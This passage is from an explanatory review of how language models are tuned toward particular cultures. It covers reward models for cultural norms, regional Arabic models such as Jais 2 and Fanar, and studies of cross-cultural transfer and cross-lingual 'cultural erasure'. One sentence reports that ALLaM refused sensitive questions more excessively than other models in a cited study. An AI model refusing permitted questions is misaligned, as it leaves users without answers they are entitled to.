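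They also used the reward model to train three chat models with GRPO. In another version, a second model added a bonus if it judged that the answer and its stated reasoning relied on the right norm. CulShield is a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge.

| Chat model | Training | NormCompass | CultureForest | CulShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 3.27 | 56.18 | 73.07 |
| Qwen3 4B | CRISP | 3.69 | 57.60 | 80.19 |
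| Qwen3 4B | CRISP and norm bonus | 3.86 | 60.28 | 77.91 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 3.71 | 60.07 | 69.59 |
| Qwen3 8B | CRISP | 3.95 | 60.08 | 74.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | CRISP and norm bonus | 4.01 | 58.75 | 74.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | None | 2.29 | 39.93 | 55.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | CRISP | 3.02 | 51.79 | 60.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | CRISP and norm bonus | 3.09 | 53.72 | 57.24 |

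The weakest model gained most on the two tests of behavior. Qwen3 8B did not improve on CultureForest and got slightly worse with the bonus, which Yuan and colleagues attribute mainly to answers in an invalid format. Training with a general reward model cut Qwen3 4B's CultureForest score from 56.18 to 23.96. A drop that steep could also come largely from formatting, so it is weak evidence that general rewards make a model's cultural behavior worse.

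GPT-5.6 Sol scores the answers in NormCompass, and its scores agreed with human scores about as closely as human scores agreed with one another. But CRISP learned from an automatic evaluator's scores on similar questions, which gives it an advantage on NormCompass. The gains on CulShield are more convincing because that test has a different format and fixed answers.

CRISP did not help in every case. Training with the reward model made answers worse when the original model had already identified the norm clearly, and the bonus only partly offset the decline. Yuan and colleagues also warn against treating the norms as rules for every member of a culture. The reward cannot account for individual differences, so an answer in which a German would rather open the gift at home gets a lower score.

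### Dependence on chat models

| Method | Starting model | Training text | Judge | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPO | A general reward model | PRISM answers from 21 language models | People, with a general reward model selecting and weighting their choices | Weighted Bradley-Terry loss |
| CultureRL | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | CultureLLM's questions and the model's own answers | GPT-4o-mini, using survey majorities | GRPO |
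| CRISP | Qwen3 and DeepSeek models | Situations from GPT and DeepSeek models, and answers from several models | An automatic evaluator, then a reward model trained on its scores | Bradley-Terry loss, then GRPO |

Of the three, only SCPO has people from the country compare answers, but it weights each comparison using a reward model built from other people's preferences. In CultureRL, survey respondents supply the positions but do not see any answers. CRISP takes its norms from existing datasets and uses language models for nearly everything else.

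### What a single score leaves out

All three methods give each answer one score per country, as if the country had one view. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this discards legitimate disagreement. One of its examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. If most raters choose 1957, a single training target treats 1963 as the worse answer, although it has a sound historical basis.

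Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each question, three of them marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of the questions, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

That 79% shows that people are often content with several answers, which need not reflect different cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they rated, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had more than one answer with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of different viewpoints. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also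 accepted one that explained the tie between language and national identity.

A reward model can also give both answers high scores, so it doesn't have to discard the second one. Most of the loss happens when developers train a chat model on those scores. At its optimum, RLHF multiplies the reference model's odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

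Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment. If raters split the same way between two answers that the reference model gives equally often, the fitted rewards would differ by only 0.02. With Ouyang and colleagues' penalty of 0.02, the ideal model would then give the majority's answer about 74% of the time. If raters split 60 to 40, it would do so about 98% of the time with a penalty five times as strong, and practically always with the original penalty.

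The Malaysian split also follows group lines. In the same survey, 73% of Malay youth supported the privileges, while 65% of young people in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. More raters would measure the national balance more precisely, but one score still wouldn't fit both groups. PRISM gives a similar example from the United States. When random groups of 100 white participants chose a model, their choice suited the population as a whole at least as well as a representative group's choice, but it left non-white participants worse off.

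An answer to the independence question can give both dates and explain them. Advice is harder because it often has to favor one course of action. CultureRL loses the most information in such cases because its norm statements record only the most common survey answer. A model that agrees with that answer therefore earns the same reward whether 51% or 99% of the country gave it.

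## A regional model with its own pipeline

The methods so far all adapt someone else's model. Some universities and governments have instead built models for their own region, which lets them choose the training text from the start. Jais 2 is a family of Arabic-centred models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in the United Arab Emirates and two companies, Inception and Cerebras. According to the developers' report, *Jais 2* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter model is the largest open Arabic-centred model trained from scratch.

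Jais 2 was therefore trained from scratch. But other models generated part of its later training text, and one of them judged its answers.

### Pre-training and the tokeniser

The developers gathered 624 billion tokens of Arabic. Most came from the first Jais model's data, which they filtered again with looser rules to keep documents that needed only some cleaning. They added smaller collections of poetry, literature, religious texts, scientific writing and 17 dialects, and experts reviewed the religious texts. The dialects account for about 600 million tokens, a thousandth of the Arabic total.

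The developers used all the Arabic text they had, but it made up only 28% of the main training mix. General web text from English collections made up 40%, mathematics 20% and code 10%. For the last tenth of training, they cut Arabic to 20% and doubled mathematics to 40%. In a small trial, a model trained with 80% Arabic in the final mix had scored slightly higher in Arabic (43.0% against 42.7%) but lower in English. The Arabic tests in these trials were versions of English benchmarks, so cultural fit played no direct part in the choice.

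The tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model processes it. One built mainly for English breaks Arabic words into many short pieces, which makes Arabic slower and more expensive to process. The developers built a new tokeniser for Jais 2 with a vocabulary of 150,272 tokens, using a sample that was 31% Arabic and 21% English. It makes the model cheaper to train and run in Arabic, but has no obvious effect on the views the model expresses.

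Pre-training probably contributes most to what a model knows about a culture, as the Swallow results in Japanese also suggest. For Jais 2, the benefit should be greatest on subjects that people mainly write about in Arabic, such as classical poetry.

### Instruction tuning

The developers then ran SFT on more than 20 million examples, some of them on Arab subjects. They collected 64,987 recipes, about 427,000 poems, and about 150,000 questions and answers from Islamweb, a website that publishes rulings on Islamic law. Gemini 2.5 Pro cleaned up the recipes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the religious answers under instructions to keep their original wording. Google's models edited this text but didn't supply its content. All the religious answers come from one site, although Muslims follow several schools of law.

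The general examples depend more on other models. They include synthetic conversations and English datasets that the developers translated where Arabic data was scarce. *Jais 2* doesn't report what share of them is translated overall. Even the Moroccan and Egyptian dialect sets, with 458,000 and 1.85 million examples, include machine-translated material from the Tülu collections. Tülu 2's data included ChatGPT conversations, so Jais 2 may have learned some of ChatGPT's replies in Moroccan or Egyptian dialect.

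The developers also used a model to generate 116,000 questions and answers about safety, 66,000 of them on regional subjects. They told the model to "Fairly represent the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims" on territorial disputes. On inequality, they told it to mention relevant government programmes, and to support the views of marginalised groups if data backs them.

### Who supplied the preferences

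The preference stage used DPO on more than 200,000 pairs, which covered general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following. *Jais 2* describes three steps:

1. The developers took prompts from public preference collections and regenerated them as better instructions.
2. To get more data, they had Jais 2 answer the new prompts.
3. A "frontier LLM" criticised each answer and provided a preferred one.

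In pairs made this way, the rejected answer comes from Jais 2 and the chosen one from the frontier model. The developers don't name that model or the public collections, or say how many pairs they translated. Arabic speakers wrote much of the pre-training text, translated sentences into their dialects and checked test questions, but the developers don't report having them choose between two answers.

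The public collections largely determine what the pairs are about, since a prompt can be rewritten without changing its subject. If those collections resemble UltraFeedback, few of the prompts concern culture. The frontier model determines what a good answer looks like.

Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that this would affect Jais 2's values mainly through pairs whose two answers express different values. For example, if someone asks about moving an elderly parent into a care home, Jais 2 might say to look after the parent at home, while the frontier model recommends weighing both options. DPO would then make Jais 2's answer, which is closer to local values, less probable. The Jais 2 developers report that DPO improved instruction following and the model's win rate in a general chat test, but they give no cultural scores from before and after DPO.

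### Results, and who made the tests

The table compares Jais 2 70B with the best open model from another developer on each test. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Jais 2 70B | Best other model | Who made the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OALL2, multiple choice in Arabic | 79.4 | 74.2 (Llama 3.3 70B) | Lead author worked on Jais 2 |
| AraGen, written answers | 70.7 | 62.6 (Qwen2.5 72B) | Lead author worked on Jais 2 |
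| Poetry analysis | 69.0 | 61.5 (Qwen2.5 72B) | Other researchers |
| Cuisine | 79.0 | 75.7 (Llama 3.3 70B) | Jais 2 team |
| Dream interpretation | 85.4 | 62.9 (ALLaM 7B) | Jais 2 team |
| Islamic knowledge, average | 76.0 | 76.3 (Qwen2.5 72B) | Jais 2 team and others |
| Arab culture, average of four tests | 69.6 | 68.6 (Qwen2.5 72B) | Jais 2 contributors led two of the four |

Jais 2's largest lead by far, 22 points, is on dream interpretation, a traditional practice with its own classical authors. The developers prepared material on this subject for both training and testing. They describe keeping test recipes and poems out of the training data but describe no such step for dreams, which makes the lead hard to trust.

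The Jais 2 team wrote the cuisine test, but Jais 2 still scored lower than Google's Gemma 3 27B on questions about whether a dish suits religious diets and fasts, 50.0% to 82.6%. It also scored lower on questions about Islamic inheritance, with 39.1% compared with 54.6% for Qwen2.5 72B, a general-purpose model.

Jais 2 led Qwen by only about a point on the average for Arab culture, the closest of these to a general measure of cultural knowledge. The developers didn't run the cultural tests on closed models such as GPT-5. They also didn't compare Jais 2's output on opinion questions with survey answers, so how closely it matches Arab public opinion is unknown.

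### Fanar and other regional projects

The main language model in Qatar's Fanar 2.0, Fanar 27B, is built on Google's Gemma 3 base model, although *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as sovereign, with "no dependency on external AI providers". Its developers trained Gemma 3 further on about 120 billion tokens of Arabic, English and code. Training a model of that size from scratch would have needed far more computing power than they had. The extra pre-training raised the average score on Arabic tests from 63.3% to 66.6% and left English scores almost unchanged.

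For SFT and preference tuning, the team used language models to score public datasets, then translated the examples it kept into Arabic and adjusted their cultural references. Other models wrote new examples, and a committee of Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Command R+ models judged them. To make some of the rejected answers culturally unsuitable, the team generated them with models that had no safety training. The final 280,000 preference pairs also drew on feedback from Fanar's users. When users disliked an answer, the team could pair it with a better one written by its models.

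The outside models used as judges must have influenced how Fanar behaves, since their scores decided which examples it learned from. Abbas and colleagues nonetheless say that outside models used for annotation and judging have no influence on the finished system's behaviour. *Fanar* (2025) reports that the team also relied mainly on model judges for the first version, but ran a user study to check whether such judgements could be trusted in Arabic. Experts also supplied preference data on disputed Islamic questions.

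Abbas and colleagues tested several regional models, including Jais 2. PalmX tests knowledge of Arab culture, and ACVA tests alignment with Arab cultural values. The last column is the Fanar team's own test, in which closed models grade written answers.

| Model | Starting point | PalmX culture | ACVA | Fanar team's cultural test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | From scratch | 75.7 | 76.3 | 3.30 |
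| ALLaM 7B | From scratch | 67.5 | 76.8 | 4.10 |
| Fanar 27B | Gemma 3 base | 72.7 | 82.7 | 4.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B chat | Gemma 3 base | 70.7 | 80.2 | 3.34 |
| Karnak 40B | Qwen 3 | 75.1 | 81.0 | 3.26 |

Fanar and Gemma's chat version share a base model, so the difference between them comes from the training that the Qatari team and Google each did afterward. Fanar led by 2 to 2.5 points on the two outside tests and by almost one point on its own team's test. That last lead is weaker evidence, because the team ran the test after each training stage and used its evaluations to guide its choice of training data.

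Jais 2 scored highest on knowledge of Arab culture but had the lowest ACVA score of the ten models tested. On the Fanar team's test, it scored about the same as Gemma. ALLaM, a much smaller model, had the lowest PalmX score in the table but scored far higher than Jais 2 on the Fanar team's test. Both Jais 2 and ALLaM were trained from scratch, so that alone can't explain the difference in their scores.

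ALLaM's preference tuning may explain its high score for suitable answers. Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) report in *ALLaM* that extensive alignment with human preferences can make a model outperform larger ones with poorer alignment. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped to compile ALLaM's training data, and that some ALLaM models started from Llama 2. Despite its high score, ALLaM had the largest excess of refusals on sensitive questions in Zahraei and Asgari's study.

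In Southeast Asia, the SEA-LION project has switched between outside base models several times. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists Llama and Gemma 2 for version 3.5, then Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 for version 4. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models built from Nvidia's Nemotron, and concludes that developers can greatly improve regional language abilities without training a model from scratch. The larger of the two also made broad gains on cultural tests. Its training included on-policy distillation, in which a model writes answers and learns from how a teacher model would have continued them. This is another way a model can pick up its teacher's preferences, even without preference pairs.

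### How much regional control achieves

The strongest reason to train a model regionally is that preference tuning and prompts can do little to supply knowledge a model lacks. A regional developer can add dialects, poetry and religious texts during pre-training, and Jais 2's results on poetry and PalmX suggest this helps. Abbas and colleagues add that owning the whole system lets a country align it with national values and change sensitive parts without waiting for a foreign company.

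But a regional project seems able to get these benefits without controlling every stage. Karnak, which another Arabic project fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen 3, came within a point of Jais 2 on PalmX and beat it on ACVA. Fanar, which was built from Google's model, outscored Google's own chat version on all three cultural tests.

There is good evidence that two regional models, Jais 2 and Fanar, still import their preferences. Both teams took material from public collections and had general-purpose models write or judge answers. It is less clear how much harm this did. Fanar's judges included a Gemma chat model, yet Fanar's answers scored well above Gemma's on the team's own cultural test. A model can judge answers by local criteria that it wouldn't follow in its own answers, at least if developers spell them out.

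A regional developer can also choose its own people to compare answers for preference training. InstructGPT needed only about 40 contractors, so a national project could afford to hire Arabic speakers for this work. It would have to recruit across the region, since Moroccans and Emiratis may disagree, and the answers they compare would need to cover the subjects on which they do.

Regional control also raises the question of who in the region decides. The benchmark that the Jais 2 team used for regional safety tests whether an answer about a regional dispute will "confirm the country's narrative and affirm its sovereign rights". The team changed one criterion so that both unbiased answers and refusals count as safe, and used GPT-5 as the judge. They also tested a safety prompt whose Arabic version requires complete neutrality on political and cultural subjects and short answers that mention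 no parties or viewpoints. With the safety prompt, the share of Jais 2 70B's answers that GPT-5 judged safe rose from 88% to 96%. A model that followed the Arabic version would rarely express any Arab point of view, even if it had been trained on a large amount of Arabic text.

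## Whether training on one culture helps another

Far more Arabic text online comes from Egypt than from the United Arab Emirates, so a regional developer could save a lot of work if training on Egyptian examples also improved a model's answers to questions about Emiratis. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of transfer across 13 Arab countries.

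### Twelve examples from one Arab country

Their questions come from ArabCulture, a set of about 3,200 statements about everyday life, each with one right ending and two wrong ones. They took 12 examples from one country, one for each topic, such as food, weddings and family relationships. They either put these examples in the prompt or trained the model on them with DITTO, a variant of DPO for very small datasets. DITTO fine-tunes the model on the examples, has it write its own answers, and then trains it to prefer the examples to those answers. It repeats the last two steps as the model changes.

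They tested each model on the remaining questions from all 13 countries, in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks a letter. The completion format has no letters, and the score depends on the probability the model gives to the right ending. Random guessing would score about 33% in either format. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over the 13 source countries.

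| Model | Multiple choice, before | Examples in prompt | DITTO | Completion, before | Examples in prompt | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.7% | +17.7 | +17.6 | 32.9% | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34.6% | +3.6 | +22.8 | 32.5% | +3.2 | +0.7 |
| ALLaM 7B | 69.9% | −14.9 | +0.1 | 36.4% | +3.5 | −1.3 |
| SILMA 9B | 70.8% | +0.5 | +1.1 | 32.4% | +1.2 | +0.5 |

The paper's main finding is that 12 examples from one country improve results for other countries by an average of 10% in the two multilingual models, Qwen and Gemma. In this table, those models gained an average of 15.4 points on multiple choice but only 1.8 on completion. The two Arabic-centred models, ALLaM and SILMA, started much higher on multiple choice and gained almost nothing there.

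If the examples had added knowledge of Arab life, completion scores should have risen much more than they did. Gemma's first multiple-choice score was barely above guessing and probably understated its knowledge. ALLaM's losses also suggest that the format matters. Twelve Egyptian examples in the prompt lowered its score by 25 points, and they can't have removed that much knowledge of the Arab world.

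Syrian examples produced the largest average gain across all models, methods and formats (5.0 points), followed by Jordanian examples (4.9). Egyptian examples came second to last (2.5), despite Egypt's large presence online, and Yemeni examples came last (1.6). But the ranking depends on which 12 examples the researchers chose. When they repeated the test on Gemma and SILMA with examples about food only, the average gain from Lebanese examples rose from 1.1 points to 6.1, though Yemeni examples came last both times.

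### Own country, neighbours and strangers

The paper's detailed results for Qwen allow a more direct check, because they show how much each country's examples helped every other country. When the examples were in the prompt, those from another Arab country helped almost as much as a country's own. A country's own examples raised its multiple-choice score by an average of 17.9 points, and another Arab country's raised it by 17.7.

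On the completion task, it did matter which country the examples came from. A country's own examples added 4.8 points, while another Arab country's added 2.7. For 12 of the 13 countries, the country's own examples helped more than the average of the other countries' examples, which is unlikely to be chance.

Almheiri and colleagues also tried 12 examples each from the United States and two Indonesian provinces, Aceh and Papua, on Qwen and ALLaM. The table shows Qwen's scores on the Arab questions with examples in the prompt.

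| Examples from | Multiple choice | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 32.9% |
| Arab countries, average | 69.3% | 35.8% |
| Aceh | 69.1% | 34.2% |
| Papua | 71.1% | 34.5% |
| United States | 68.7% | 35.0% |

On multiple-choice questions, examples from Papua worked better than those from the average Arab country. ALLaM also scored higher after DITTO training with American examples (73.3%) than with Arab ones (70.0%). Almheiri and colleagues suggest that the American examples worked because seven of the 12 didn't conflict with Arab values. A simpler explanation is that almost any dozen examples can teach a model how to answer these questions.

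The completion scores suggest that shared culture may help a little. Qwen gained most from a country's own examples, less from those of other Arab countries, and least from those outside the region. In all four models, when the examples were in the prompt, countries nearer to the source of the examples gained slightly more on completion, but distance hardly mattered on multiple choice. These effects are only a point or two, and with DITTO the American examples beat the Arab average even on completion.

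The researchers also examined Qwen's internal activity after training it on Emirati examples. A simple classifier could now recognise Emirati questions more easily from this activity, but it was no better at recognising other countries' questions. Scores still rose for every country, so the gains elsewhere probably didn't come from clearer internal representations of those countries.

### Six cultures in one matrix

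Le Bellier (2026), in *Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l'adaptation des grands modèles de langues*, tuned a separate copy of OLMo 7B for each of six countries: Spain, Mexico, China, South Korea, Iran and Algeria. The data were English multiple-choice questions from BLEnD. One question is about a common snack for preschool children in Spain, and the options are candy, *cilok*, egg and fruit. Each option is an answer that people in a different country gave to the same question. Le Bellier kept all versions of a question together when dividing the data, so a model tested on Spanish snacks had not trained on Korean ones.

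The study used two kinds of soft prompt. Prompt tuning adds 16 learned tokens before the question, while prefix tuning adds learned numbers at every layer and trains about 1,000 times as many parameters. Averaging the reported results gives these gains in percentage points.

| Method | Tested on the same country | Tested on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | +11.3 | +0.7 |
| Prefix tuning | +12.3 | about +5 |

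Prompt tuning produced almost no transfer between countries, and tuning on Spain, Mexico or South Korea lowered scores for Iran. With prefix tuning, every model improved on every country. Under both methods, gains were much larger for the country used in tuning, so they were partly country-specific, unlike the multiple-choice gains in the Arab study. But repeated runs often differed by 5 to 10 points, and there is little evidence that related cultures help each other most. With prefix tuning, Algeria and Iran helped each other more than any third country helped either, but the same was true of China and Mexico.

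To check whether the models had simply learned to answer with a letter, Le Bellier tuned another model on the same kind of questions with the country names removed. It scored between 42% and 54% on the six countries, well below the original model's 55% to 74%. Le Bellier concludes that learning the format can't explain the gains.

The check doesn't show this. When no country is named, "What is a common snack for preschool kids?" has four right answers, and the training data marked one of them as correct roughly at random. The model learned to choose letters with almost no regard for the options, which would lower any model's score. The check also used prompt tuning, but nearly all the transfer came from prefix tuning.

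Another possible explanation is the way BLEnD builds its options. A model can do well by picking the option it most associates with the named country. OLMo could learn this strategy from training on Chinese questions, then apply it to questions about Algeria using only what it already knew about that country.

### Unseen groups in Singapore

Transfer can also happen between groups within a country. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to 214 World Values Survey questions. They trained seven open models to give the most common answer in each of 50 groups, defined by sex, age, ethnicity or religion, or by sex and one of the others. They then tested the models on 48 new combinations, such as Malays aged 55 to 64 or Indian Hindus.

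Average accuracy on the new groups rose from 45.0% to 62.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 57.4% without special training. Gains ranged from 2.9 percentage points for Phi-4-mini to 36.4 for Sailor2, a model built for Southeast Asia. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models learned to combine parts of an identity, so a developer may not need data on every combination.

The models were tested on new groups but had already seen the 214 questions in training. On 49 of the questions, every group had the same most common answer, and on many others most groups agreed. A model could therefore improve a lot by learning the usual Singaporean answer to each question and ignoring the description of the person. The groups also shared respondents, since an older Malay woman counted towards the answers for Malays, for women and for her age group. Comparing the models with a rule that always gives the national majority's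 answer would show how much they had learned about groups.

Open-ended answers improved much less, so learning to output the right number for a group evidently did little to change what the models said when speaking for that group. Tan and colleagues had each model explain its view in conversation and used a Mistral model to compare the result with GPT-4.1's answer. The tuned models' win rate rose by only 2.2 percentage points on values and 1.1 overall, and several of the changes were not statistically significant.

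The paper also reports that training widened the disparity between groups, measured by how far off each answer was. This is true in relative terms, but the absolute gap shrank between, for example, Malays aged 55 to 64 and Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24. The difference in their average error fell from 0.081 to 0.060 of the answer scale. Both groups' errors fell, but the Chinese group's fell by a larger proportion, so the Malay group's error rose from 1.35 to 1.39 times the Chinese group's. Older Malays gained less accuracy than most groups despite starting near the bottom.

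### When aligning languages hides local answers

Some transfer is harmful. Developers train models to treat English and Korean alike so that a model that learns a fact in English also knows it in Korean. But the answer to "What is the emergency number?" shouldn't carry over, because it depends on the country. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, call the loss of such local answers "cultural erasure".

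They applied four methods to Google's Gemma 3 12B base model in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic:

- Translated instructions: SFT on 6,000 English conversations translated into each language.
- Cross-lingual optimisation: a version of DPO that prefers an answer in the question's language to the same answer in another language.
- Middle-layer alignment: SFT plus an objective that makes the model's internal activity more alike for a sentence and its translation.
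- English steering: a steering vector that moves activations towards those for English, with no training.

Middle-layer alignment shows the idea most clearly. Its extra objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_{\text{src}},\,h_{\text{tgt}})}}{\sum_{b} e^{\cos(h_{\text{src}},\,h_b)}}$$

Here $h_{\text{src}}$ and $h_{\text{tgt}}$ are the average activations for a sentence and its translation, and the sum runs over the sentences in the same training batch. The loss falls as a sentence and its translation become more similar to each other than to unrelated sentences.

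Han and colleagues tested shared knowledge with academic questions from Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. They tested knowledge of local culture with BLEnD, but removed the country's name from each question so that the model had to infer the country from the language.

| Method | Shared knowledge | Local culture |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| Translated instructions | 59.7% | 46.9% |
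| English steering | 59.1% | 47.0% |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| Middle-layer alignment | 61.2% | 45.0% |

All four methods improved shared knowledge and lowered accuracy on local culture. The two that improved shared knowledge most also lowered local accuracy most. This may be partly because Han and colleagues trained those two with a learning rate ten times the one they used for translated instructions.

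The likely mechanism is that alignment weakens the language cue. In this test, the only sign that a question concerns Korea is that it is written in Korean. If training makes the model represent the Korean question more like its English translation, the model becomes less likely to give a Korean answer. About 40% of the BLEnD questions included an option from the United States or Britain, and the three trained models chose that option more often as training went on.

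The model trained with cross-lingual optimisation still retained some of the knowledge. Han and colleagues built a second steering vector from the average difference in activations between questions with and without the country's name. This vector worked best at layer 28 of 48, while English steering worked best at layer 20. Their remedy, Surgical Steering, applies each vector at the layer where it works best. It raised the original model's score on local culture from 47.6% to 55.4%, and the cross-lingually trained model's score from 44.3% to 50.9%. Shared knowledge improved slightly in both. With steering applied to both, the cross-lingually trained model was still 4.5 points behind the original on local culture, so steering didn't recover everything.

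The local vector accounted for nearly all of the original model's improvement, and alone brought the model to 55.3%. Because that vector comes from questions that name the country, it may mainly restore information that the test questions omit. Where an application already has the user's country on record, adding it to the prompt might have the same effect.

Other experiments found less erasure. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, trained three chat models to answer consistently across languages, using factual, academic or commonsense questions. The training caused no systematic loss of accuracy on a multiple-choice test of regional facts. On questions whose right answers differ between English and Chinese, accuracy in Chinese changed by between −1.5 and +0.5 points in one comparison.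 But the training had made the models only slightly more consistent on regional facts, so there was little alignment to cause harm. The researchers also asked BLEnD questions without options or country names. On these, accuracy in languages other than English fell in six of nine combinations of model and training data, by up to 4.3 points.

A model is sometimes right to ignore the language of the question. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) describe models that answer a British user with Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish, although the user's culture hasn't changed. Resck and colleagues' preference tuning made such answers more consistent while largely preserving cultural knowledge. Han and colleagues' test would count a shift towards the British answer as erasure,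 which is correct for a Spanish user but not for a British user writing in Spanish.

### Three explanations of a gain

Suppose training on Jordanian examples improves a model's score for Syria. The two countries may share customs, so facts about one are often true of the other. The model may have learned the format of the test, or it may have improved at something more general, such as understanding Arabic or using the country named in a question. To separate these explanations, researchers need to vary both the training data and the test while keeping the number of examples and the language the same.

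| Explanation | Training on a distant culture | Training on non-cultural questions | Testing in another format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared culture | Much smaller gain | No gain | Gain remains |
| Learned format | Same gain | Same gain | Gain disappears |
| General ability | Similar gain | Gain, if they use the same ability | Gain remains |

Most studies lack a control trained on non-cultural questions, but *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Attia, Diab and Solorio, 2026) includes one. It trained four models on about 1,000 examples at a time and tested them on 180 questions about six Arab countries. Training on ArabCulture lowered the average score by 0.4 points, while training on another cultural dataset raised it by 0.3. Training on questions about Arabic language and grammar raised it by 2.4 points, and all four models improved.

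A gain of 2.4 points is only about four questions, and material written by Arabic speakers contains some culture even when it is about grammar. Still, the result points to general ability more than cultural knowledge. It also helps to explain the Arab study. When Attia and colleagues trained on the right answers alone, without lettered options, ArabCulture gave no benefit. ArabCulture may have raised multiple-choice scores so much in the earlier study mainly because its examples showed the model the multiple-choice format.

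Qi and colleagues found direct evidence that question format affects transfer. Training models with their most reliable method on commonsense questions with lettered options made the models 4 to 7 points more consistent on an academic test in the same format. Training on factual questions with written answers barely changed consistency on that test.

Most other studies use only part of the design. Almheiri and colleagues included distant cultures and a second format, but no non-cultural examples. Le Bellier compared distant cultures and attempted a format control, but tested in only one format. Tan and colleagues added open-ended answers, but did not train on any other country or subject. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) reports that a model for text and images also improved in languages outside its cultural training data, but its developers also trained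 it on general multilingual examples, which could have caused the gain.

CARE came closer because it used both foreign pairs and general preference data, but the foreign pairs helped only in Chinese. *Aligned but Flattened* tried leaving out the American and Australian answers, but did not try leaving out an equal amount of data from other countries.

The Arab study's missing control could easily be added by replacing the Jordanian questions with 12 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about arithmetic or grammar. If these also raised Qwen's score by 17 points, there would be no reason to credit the multiple-choice gain to Jordanian culture.
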